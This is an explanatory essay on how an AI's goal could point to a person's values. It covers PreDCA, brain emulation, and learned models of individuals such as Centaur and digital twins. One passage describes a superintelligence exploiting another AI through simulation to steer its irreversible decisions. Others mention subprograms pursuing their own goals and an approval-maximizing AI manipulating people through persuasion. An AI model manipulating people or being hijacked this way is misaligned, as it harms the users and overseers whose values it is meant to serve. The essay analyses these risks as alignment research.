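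Suppose Alice makes a thousand yes/no decisions. A goal that takes 100 bits to describe, such as keeping her garden healthy, explains 900 of them, and the other 100 are mistakes. If ξ treats all policies equally, a random policy does at least as well by that goal with probability about 2^−535, so g is 535 bits and the goal scores 535 − 100 = 435. Under the utility function "do exactly what Alice did", no other policy does as well as hers, so g is 1,000 bits. Describing this function takes 100 bits for the garden and about 464 bits to list the mistakes, so it scores about 1,000 − 564 = 436. The scores are too close to show whether Alice cares about her garden or wants to make precisely the mistakes she made.

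Kosoy and Appel suggest a ξ that favours simple policies. The copying function then scores about zero, because ξ gives Alice's policy roughly the weight its complexity allows. But the policy "pursue the garden goal perfectly" may need a program hardly longer than the goal itself. If so, ξ gives it a weight of about 2^−100, g can't be much above 100 bits, and the garden goal scores about zero too. Penalising long running times might separate the two scores, since pursuing a goal perfectly can take enormous amounts of computation, while Alice's policy runs on a brain.

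A commenter on PreDCA objected that the formula would find Alice's current values, not the ones she would hold after reflection. Suppose U₁ values happiness as certain chemical states in the brain, and U₂ values happiness as a wiser Alice would understand it. Her everyday behaviour serves both about equally well, so the formula would favour the simpler one, which is probably U₁. If U₂ takes 50 more bits to describe, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^50. Supporters of the proposal expect simplicity to help, because biases take extra bits to describe and a simple utility function will leave them out. The formula could remove both biases and moral subtleties, since the subtleties can be just as complicated.

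PreDCA treats the goal as already present in Alice's past behaviour, so it doesn't use the long simulated deliberation of Christiano's formula and QACI, and there is no thousand-year simulation in which small errors can grow. Any moral progress would have to come from the inferred goal itself, for example because Alice already cares about finding out what is right.

### What remains of the four demands

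The designer doesn't write any laws of physics into the goal, but she does have to choose the language in which the AI measures simplicity, the distribution ξ, and the criteria that classify someone as the user. A rough model of humans from cognitive science also describes the world, and it could be wrong.

Coverage becomes easier to satisfy, because a hypothesis can leave unknown physics open. In the original post, each hypothesis consists of beliefs over a set of definite physical states. Physicists describe a quantum world with a density matrix instead, so Kosoy and Appel listed quantum mechanics as an open problem. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later proposed a way to handle it. But the framework also requires coverage of minds, because the list of programs has to contain Alice. Someone who believes no program could be a person would think the pointer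 refers to nobody, however good the physics.

The AI doesn't need to know the true laws of physics, but it must know enough to see that the world would look different if Alice's program had given another output. It also has to reconstruct what she did before it existed, using only present evidence such as photographs, purchases and memories. One reader worried that someone could destroy or fake this evidence. A defender replied that a powerful AI should be able to detect such tampering, and that one unable to do so would be less dangerous in general. This reply is weaker if the tampering affects the goal but leaves the AI's other abilities intact, as destroying part of an archive would.

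Kosoy argues that infra-Bayesian physicalist agents can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because the world may contain traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo. She argues that they can learn about computable mathematics, given enough computing power, and then plan well according to their prior over physical worlds. So the AI's behaviour still depends on how much weight that prior gives to each physical hypothesis.

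Fidelity may be the hardest of the demands to meet, because Alice probably isn't an exact copy of any program. Suppose a program gives Alice's answer to each yes/no question 99% of the time, and noise in her neurons reverses it the other 1%. As with the noisy lamp, the transform guarantees a 98% probability that the world runs the program on any one question. Over a thousand questions with independent noise, the guaranteed probability that it runs the program on all of them is at most about two in a billion. Kosoy and Appel allow for programs that run partly or with some probability, but it takes thousands of decisions to show a personality. Treating the noise as an extra input to the program would help if the program is right about everything else.

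### The monotonicity principle

In this framework, the agent acts as if running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy calls it the strongest objection to the framework. It arises because the transform can never rule out that more programs are running than the agent knows about, and the agent judges by the worst case. Suppose Alice gives an empty world a loss of 5 and a world that runs a torture program a loss of 10. The torture program might be running unnoticed in the empty world, so the agent gives that world a loss of 10 too and has no reason to prefer it.

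Kosoy illustrated the monotonicity principle with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room. The agent must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. For any such agent, destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. Most people think some lives are worse than nothing, so an AI that inferred Alice's values under this constraint would get some of them wrong.

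Kosoy and Appel discuss four responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension for agents like us. The formalism may be wrong, although the simplest fix breaks the theorems about coarse and detailed descriptions. An agent may never be certain that death is final, so apparent preferences for death could reflect beliefs about what comes after it. The last response is that people should accept the odd conclusions. Kosoy and Appel expect little harm in practice, since an AI would seldom have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. They add that an AI serving several users might create a separate world for each, and one user's world could contain things that horrify another.

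The original post now has a note that there seem to be ways around the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes one. Its author argues that the framework also solves problems it wasn't designed for. For example, a suffering mind that an AI simulates internally counts like any other, because only the computation matters. The author takes this as evidence that the framework captures something deep about agents. This evidence is hard to weigh, because each solution depends largely on the assumption that value belongs to computations.

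### Estimates, attackers and the current proposal

No computer can calculate K(U), and nobody could compare Alice with every possible policy. Supporters answer, as they do for QACI, that the AI would estimate these quantities more and more accurately. One reader objected that an imperfect search for good policies can itself produce subprograms that pursue their own goals. PreDCA's defence assumes that a future learning theory will provide guarantees against this, and another commenter complained that this assumption now contained the hard part of the problem.

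Simulated agents in distant universes are a threat here too. Kosoy and Appel describe a superintelligence, Mu, that simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa and gives its simulation a very short bridge rule. Kappa then becomes nearly certain that it is inside the simulation, and Mu can exploit this when Kappa faces an irreversible decision. Physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, so Mu loses that advantage. According to Kosoy and Appel, attacks remain possible, but the false hypotheses no longer overwhelm the true one. PreDCA's classification step is meant to reject any remaining attackers, so its rough model of a human is also a security measure.

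The proposal's name has changed since 2022. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request to hire a third researcher at her group CORAL, Kosoy lists physicalist superimitation as one candidate for an alignment protocol that the group could prove effective under clear assumptions. In a more recent discussion she defends computational superimitation, or COSI, which appears to be the latest version. She hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence on it, but only after researchers have reduced its assumptions to a simple core, connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and tested them on small models, and only if there is no time to wait for stronger evidence because other projects are about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

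## Describing the person at the level of neurons instead of particles

The proposals so far rely on a formula to find Alice in a recording, through a file or among the programs that the world runs. A designer could skip the search and write Alice into the goal as a whole brain emulation, a program that simulates her brain cell by cell. "Neuron" would then be a term inside the program, so a new theory of physics would not make it obsolete. But the designer would have to decide which details of Alice's brain to include, and any detail left out would be missing from the person whose judgment the AI follows.

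Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Building an emulation of Alice requires a database of the parts of her brain and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but not an understanding of how she thinks. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the real memory or report that there is none. This difference matters for a value pointer, which mostly concerns things that Alice never wrote down.

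### Where the details stop mattering

A model can leave out particles and still describe Alice if her brain has scale separation, meaning that its large, slow parts behave the same way regardless of the details of its small, fast parts. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom, and a program that imitates an old computer can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies change the large ones, so a forecast of the flow has to include the small eddies.

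In the brain, the cut-off might lie at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, if a simple rule for the signal's strength can replace the chemistry. It might lie lower, at the concentrations of molecules, or higher, at small columns of neurons. Columns look less likely, because experimenters have influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a cut-off exists somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible without one.

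They list eleven levels of detail and estimate what running a human brain in real time would require at each, though they give no full estimates for the two coarsest levels, which describe modules and regions of the brain, or for the finest, quantum mechanics.

| Level | What the model adds | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
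| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
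| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The processing figure for level 4 may be ten times too low, since its stated inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. Supercomputers first passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. A thousand years of thought at level 5 would take about 3 × 10³² operations, which is far too many to run today but well within the 10⁵⁰-step limit a designer might add to Christiano's formula. A model of every molecule would exceed that limit.

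In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop behind the 2008 report, participants generally agreed that a level from 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. John Fiala, who proposed the original list of levels, considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and others put the minimum at level 5.

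A pointer may need more than the workshop had in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom count a program as an emulation of an individual if its activity resembles her brain's more closely than any other brain's does. A program could meet this standard and still disagree with Alice about whether to break a promise, as an identical twin might. An emulation needs to model less biology to deliberate for a week, as in QACI, than for an unbroken century. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation that only has to work for a few days could ignore the growth of new neurons. Over months, however, neurons grow and lose branches, and an emulation whose synapses never changed could not form long-term memories.

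### Flies, worms and a cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2008, the only complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was a worm's. Researchers now have one for the adult fruit fly's brain, and Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used it to build a model of 127,400 neurons at roughly level 4, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. Connection strengths come from the wiring diagram, and the modellers had only one number left to choose, the effect of a single synapse.

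They switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, would fire. It fired in every run with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled. The team then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would not extend it, 4 did.

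That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. Always answering "no" would have scored 87%, so a more informative result is that the fly model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with one false alarm. Some of its failures come from chemistry that it leaves out. A cell type called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies, but not in the model. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, a kind of chemical messenger, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Neurons in the model are also silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect.

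Newer work connects the wiring to a body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the wiring into the controller of a simulated fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (preprint, October 2026) reports behaviour from an untrained model. Results without training are better evidence about the wiring, because training can teach many different networks to move a body.

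The worm *C. elegans* shows why it is risky to rely on wiring alone. It has about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. They found that signals often travel differently from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Neural networks trained on recordings of worm neurons can predict their activity for only about twenty seconds.

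Work on mammals is at a much earlier stage. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimetre, about 0.2%, of one mouse's brain. This piece contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have checked the automatic tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded how more than 70,000 neurons in the living mouse responded to videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses these recordings to study how a neuron's structure relates to what it does. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

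Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI tracing has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. Even so, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts an emulated human brain a few decades away.

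Money would not solve every problem. Mapping the wiring requires slicing up a dead brain, so the AI could no longer ask Alice anything, and nobody could check the emulation's later answers against hers. No method can record most of a living person's neurons, so the emulation's builders would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. *In Silico*, an article from 2021, warns that models based on wiring may be severely limited if they lack data on ion channels, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Nobody has established which of these details a faithful emulation needs, so the workshop's answer of levels 4 to 6 is still an expert guess.

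### Matching a spread of conclusions

Even perfect physics would not guarantee that an emulation reached the same conclusion as the real Alice. Synapses are unreliable and molecules move at random, so two exact copies of Alice in identical rooms would soon type different sentences. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so a strict definition of emulation would probably rule out emulating any brain. Their softer standard requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

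Exact physics is also a strange standard for a long deliberation, because an exact simulation of Alice would die at around ninety. A formula that gives her a thousand years to deliberate has to change her biology or keep restarting her. The closest available standard is an exact simulation of Alice that restarts every week with her notes, which gives a probability distribution over conclusions.

Suppose exact Alice reaches conclusion A 70% of the time and conclusion B 30% of the time. A model that reaches A 68% of the time is close to her, with a total variation distance of 0.02. A model that always reaches A matches her most likely conclusion, but its distance from her is 0.30.

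This distance limits how badly the AI can go wrong if the formula averages over her conclusions. Call the distance d, and let each conclusion be a utility function with values between 0 and 1. The average score of any action then differs by at most d between exact Alice and the model. The AI chooses the action with the highest score in the model. That score can be up to d too high, and the score of the truly best action can be up to d too low, so the AI loses at most 2d. With d = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale.

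In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Rabinovich is more pessimistic. He expects that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function would look extremely different from maximizing the right one, because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. This doesn't conflict with the 2d bound, which requires the conclusions to match on every outcome, including outcomes nobody has imagined. A model could seem close to Alice when tested on familiar outcomes but differ from her on unfamiliar ones, which a powerful optimizer would look for.

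The bound also treats exact Alice as the standard. If random noise in her brain decides which of two moral theories she ends up with, the goal is an average of both theories, and more accurate physics would not change that.

### An error budget for a long deliberation

Consider a deliberation made up of T decisions, such as which argument to accept or which question to take up next. At each one, the model decides differently from how exact Alice would have decided in the same situation, with the same noise, with probability ε. The chance of at least one divergence is at most the sum of the separate chances:

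P(any divergence in T decisions) ≤ T · ε

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and T is a million, which is fewer than three decisions a day over a thousand years, then T · ε = 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here, but 100 is also the expected number of divergences. If divergences are independent, the chance of having none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Keeping the chance of any divergence below 1% would require an ε of one in a hundred million.

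A hundred divergences might still be harmless if the gap each one opens shrinks afterward. Suppose a divergence moves Alice's view by one unit on some scale, and rereading and arguing remove 0.1% of the remaining gap at each later decision. The next divergence comes after 10,000 decisions on average, and by then less than 0.01% of the gap is left. If each decision instead widens the gap by 0.1%, it grows to about 22,000 units over the same 10,000 decisions.

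There are reasons to expect errors to be corrected. If Alice overlooks a good argument on Monday, she can still find it on Friday, and she can keep notes, check her reasoning and compare the work of several copies of herself. Mathematicians with different starting points prove the same theorems. Brains also tolerate disruption. People whose brain activity stopped during a near-drowning in cold water have recovered with their personalities intact.

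However, ethics has no equivalent of checking a proof. Someone who adopts a principle early will interpret later arguments in terms of it, and may never read the book that would have changed her mind. Early decisions also determine which questions she asks next, so two versions of Alice could soon be thinking about different things. Arguments will bring the model back to Alice's view only if it shares her sense of what a good argument is.

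Amplification is less damaging than it looks because it also amplifies Alice's own noise. Suppose her noise flips one decision in a hundred, or 10,000 in the whole deliberation. Each flip pushes her view one unit up or down at random, and nothing corrects it. The pushes partly cancel, so their typical total is √10,000 = 100 units. If the model's 100 extra divergences are also random, the typical total rises to about 100.5, and d is about a quarter of a percentage point. But if all 100 push in the same direction, they move the centre of the spread by 100 units, and d is 38 percentage points.

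A designer can therefore tolerate many random errors, as long as they are small compared with the brain's own noise. Consistent errors do far more harm, and leaving out a whole process, such as hunger or fatigue, is likely to cause them.

### Simplifications as value choices

Rabinovich's objection that simplifying a brain means making assumptions about ethics applies to more than hunger. He does his best thinking on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so whoever stands in for humanity would need a body and surroundings that suit them. He thinks the proposal replaces the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with questions like how long to run the simulation. He doubts that anyone has strong enough intuitions about these new questions. He was criticizing Christiano's formula, where the recording determines most of the model. The objection is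 stronger for a hand-built emulation, because the designer makes each choice herself.

She can include the body with little extra computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses needs several hundred trillion operations per second, and a detailed set of muscles perhaps a hundred trillion more. Together that is at most about a thousandth of what even the level 4 brain needs. The blood chemistry behind hunger also takes little computation, because it involves some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds that mostly change no faster than once a second. Leaving out the senses altogether would also be a mistake because people deprived of sensation or movement start to think and perceive worse within a few days.

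Even if the model includes hunger, somebody still has to decide how often Alice eats. The same is true of a simulation accurate to the last atom, where Alice also needs a room, a menu and a time limit. More detail answers the part of the objection about omissions, but not the part about her circumstances. So the objection is a weak argument for modeling particles instead of neurons, and a stronger one against any goal that depends on an imagined deliberation.

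The best reply is to let Alice choose. She could ask for a walk, a meal, an earlier end, or for the whole deliberation to be rerun under other conditions, and the formula would count these requests as part of her judgment. This is similar to Christiano's advice in *What is paul-boxing?* to ask people what they want, which he says can also happen in a hypothetical simulation. The reply works for anything Alice can notice and undo, but fails if a simplification removes her reason to object to it. If sympathy does depend partly on being able to go hungry, an Alice who never feels hunger might see no reason to ask for it back.

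For those cases, the designer could compare versions. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using a model at the highest possible resolution as a gold standard and testing how far simpler models can depart from it before the effects become noticeable. If a hungry Alice and a well-fed Alice reach the same spread of conclusions, it doesn't matter morally which one the designer uses. If they don't, someone has to choose, but the choice is at least explicit. The evidence would have to come from short runs and the AI's estimates.

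Someone who shares Rabinovich's worry could still accept many simplifications. Replacing individual molecules with concentrations, or the brain's noise with pseudorandom numbers, should not favour one moral view over another. Rabinovich raises the possibility of a model that gets hungry but makes no decisions while hungry. Neither side should accept frozen synapses, or a brain without the chemicals that regulate mood, which Sandberg and Bostrom think are probably crucial to model. The two sides would disagree about a fixed, comfortable room, which a defender could allow as long as Alice can leave it.

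Ageing is harder for both. The designer has to stop it or restart Alice, and either way the designer decides how set in her ways Alice may become. Nothing in Alice's brain determines how open to new arguments she should be at four hundred.

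## Replacing physics with a learned model of the person

A designer who can't describe Alice's brain could instead record her answers to thousands of questions, train a neural network to predict those answers, and define the value of an outcome by what the network outputs when asked whether the outcome is good. The formula then needs no locator and no description of particles or neurons, so a new theory of physics wouldn't affect it.

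Christiano's formula also picks a program by its fit to a recording, but it searches over all programs and favors short ones. Training searches only the possible settings of one network, usually starting from a language model that already predicts the writing of millions of people. The language model replaces the universal prior. This helps when Alice has given only a few hundred answers, but where those answers don't settle a question, the trained model gives the language model's default answer.

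### What the goal refers to

Suppose the network outputs yes to draining a marsh to build a hospital, and the next day Alice says no. If the goal is the network's output, draining the marsh is good by definition, and Alice's objection doesn't change that, because the goal refers only to a network that resembles her. This goal is completely precise, since it consists of a file of numbers and a rule for computing with them. But an AI that maximizes it would search for the outcomes with the highest scores, including strange ones where the network's answers have nothing to do with Alice's.

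If the goal is Alice's judgment, the network is only evidence about it, and its "yes" output was a mistake. The designer probably wanted this goal, but the formula now has to specify whose "no" counts as a correction. "The person whose answers are in the training data" identifies Alice as a cause of the data, but her keyboard and anyone who borrowed it are also causes.

A compromise is to define the goal as what the network would output after training on arbitrarily many of Alice's answers. But she will never give most of those answers, so the definition depends on what she would have said, which is what the network was supposed to supply. In practice, the designer could keep asking the real Alice and retraining the network. The pointer then refers to whoever sits at a certain keyboard, which takes little physics to describe, but it works only while Alice is alive and is the one typing.

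### Centaur and its critics

The case for dropping physics depends on how well learned models predict people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Llama further on the choices. Training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

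The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured the loss from Christiano's formula in different units, so a lower score means the model gave more probability to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialized models from cognitive science. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models.

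Centaur also did better than its rivals on experiments that were not in its training data. One told participants a story about magic carpets, where the training data had the same task with spaceships. Another let them choose among three slot machines, a number that never occurs in the training data. The result is weaker for logic problems based on the Law School Admission Test, where Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92 (lower is better). Questions on that test have five options. If the experiment kept all five, both models did worse than giving each option equal probability, which would score 1.61.

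These results are about populations. When Centaur played whole experiments by itself, it reproduced the mixture of learning styles found among human players, but a pointer to Alice's values must identify her style. Centaur adapts to a participant a little, because it predicts each choice from their earlier choices in the session. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out information about individual differences, such as age and personality.

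*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as a theory of the mind, and about taking matching behaviour as a sign that the model works as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its memory in 2025 and found that it could repeat strings of 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven. A designer of pointers needs the model's answers to be right, whether or not it works like a mind. But a model of a person shouldn't be able to repeat 256 digits, and this error appeared on a test that no experimenter would give to people.

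### Predicting one person

Studies of digital twins, which are models of particular individuals, come closer to what a pointer needs. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 all of each participant's earlier answers and told it to respond to the new studies as that person would. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

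They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 gets 0.83. They also measured the correlation between twins and people on each question, which shows whether people who score higher than others also have higher-scoring twins.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
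|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy in the last row has nothing to do with the individual. The full set of answers scored only 0.002 higher than the demographic facts, which could be chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 the twins still account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues give a small example of how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. One person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 4. If their twins predict 3 and 3, each is off by one. If better information changes the predictions to 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but they are now in the right order.

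The twins' answers were also closer to GPT-4.1's answers than to those of the people they modeled. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the person's, 0.175 away from GPT-4.1's answer with no information about the person, and 0.132 away from its answer with only demographic facts. A pointer built on such a twin would refer mostly to GPT-4.1's default answers for someone of Alice's age, income and politics.

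Some of the errors were systematic, and systematic errors do the most damage over a long deliberation. Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, minded algorithmic hiring less, and knew facts that their humans didn't. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, so the pointer's quality would depend on who Alice is.

Errors about individuals can cancel in an average, so a model that is useful for opinion research may still be useless as a pointer to one person's values. The twins' averages weren't very accurate either, missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten people.

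Park, Zou and colleagues report more encouraging results. In 2024 they used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The study became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since revised it as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

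On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, always picking the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations built from demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, and simulations built from interviews and other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the best simulations closed two thirds of the gap between picking the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. A model can still predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. If someone says yes nine times out of ten, her answers on two occasions match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time.

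The interviews didn't help predict what people did in five economic games with real money. The average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographic facts, 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys, and 0.21 when people's own second attempts served as the prediction. A pointer trained on Alice's stated opinions could therefore miss values that show only when acting on them requires her to give something up.

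The two studies may disagree because their questions differed. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which a long interview also covers, although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially. Peng and colleagues included tasks they had just invented. Newer models might also do better, but none of the models Peng and colleagues tried in place of GPT-4.1, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, gave better results overall.

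Comparisons with the 2024 version are also complicated because it calculated correlations across questions for each person. Nearly everyone rates murder as worse than bad parking, so a model with no information about the individual does well on that measure.

Some of the shortfall comes from the data, not the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), another digital-twin study, calls every digital twin a lossy representation because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

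### A network that predicts planets without Newton's law

Even if better data raised all of these numbers, we could still doubt the model's answers to questions unlike those in the recording. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using planets, where everyone agrees on the right underlying model. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

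Johannes Kepler reached a similar point in the seventeenth century. His ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but didn't explain why they moved that way or apply to anything else. Newton's law of gravitation did both. It gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had arrived at something like this law, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. The researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

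They then trained it on forces from ten thousand solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

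This test may be partly unfair to the network, because the force depends on the planets' masses and the network could learn very little about them from its training data. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the mass shows up mainly as a slight wobble in its sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 times the Earth-Sun distance, but the training data rounded positions to about 0.014 times that distance. The data do clearly show the planet's distance to its sun, though, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

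The same paper describes networks that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When the researchers trained one network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal next moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as on the true one. The original training had only required it to distinguish between boards when the difference affected the next move. Similarly, training a network on Alice's answers doesn't require it to distinguish between two possible Alices who answer every recorded question alike.

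*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the planet network missed the law and describes the reason as unclear so far. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, by building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. For Alice, the equivalent would be building in a theory of how people think. The designer would then be writing part of the description by hand again, and could get it wrong.

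None of this matters for questions close to the training data. Kepler's ellipses are good enough to predict where Mars will be. Centaur's success with magic carpets shows that a learned model can handle some novelty, though only the story of the task changed. Asking for forces changed the task itself, and so does asking a network trained on Alice's everyday opinions whether people should be allowed to copy their own minds.

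People tend to stay with a preselected option. The digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect the language model had read about the famous experiment. Testing a person model on well-known questions can therefore make it look better than it is.

### The argument from lack of feedback

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2016 online discussion that some predictions about people are much safer to rely on than others. Kosoy had suggested defining mathematically what it means for a physical agent to have certain values, then building a procedure that takes an agent and returns its values. PreDCA is a later plan of this kind. Taylor doubted that it would work, partly because nobody could tell if the procedure was wrong, so its designers would have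 to get cognitive science, decision theory and the choice of prior right at the first attempt.

In contrast, a prediction of what Alice will say this afternoon can be checked by the evening. Taylor therefore thought that a somewhat wrong prior about human behaviour would probably do little harm if the AI used it only for short-term predictions. She granted that the designer could still misuse good predictions, for example in the rule for imitating Alice or choosing actions Alice would approve of, but she thought this problem was much easier.

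Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard but argued that if someone can state what successful research on human psychology would look like, the designer can put that statement into the goal and leave the research to the AI. She also asked Taylor to imagine a cooperative alien species. Thousands of brilliant people who studied it for generations would presumably come to understand its values, and could then do the same for a second species and a third. That process resembles the discovery of physical laws, which Solomonoff induction formalizes mathematically, so she expected that mathematics could capture it too.

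She also objected to the alternative. She wrote that letting an AI act on people's short-term wishes is like giving an ape access to the controls of nuclear missiles. An AI that maximizes approval might find something extremely persuasive instead of something good.

Christiano doubted that a person has a fixed set of values for the procedure to find. A person might consist of several processes that want different things, or end up with different values depending on the order in which she thinks about them. His own formula avoids this problem by predicting what people do as they reflect, whatever they are like inside.

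Kosoy thought that a good procedure would recover the results of reflection anyway. In her example, a person usually takes homeopathic pills because she expects them to work, but when she has time to think, she takes whichever pill the evidence supports. The procedure should infer that she wants the pill that works, even though she rarely takes it. This inference depends on trusting her careful choices and treating her hurried ones as mistakes. That seems right for medicine, but in ethics people disagree about whether a careful argument should override a strong first reaction.

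She also proposed getting feedback by generating artificial agents with known values, training the procedure on their behaviour until it returns the right values, and then applying it to humans. Christiano replied that real people would be far more complex than any agent the designer could generate, so the plan relied on strong assumptions about how training transfers to new cases. The planet network supports his worry, because it performed almost perfectly on its training task and failed on a closely related one. Artificial agents could still expose a bad procedure, since one that fails on simple agents is unlikely to work on Alice.

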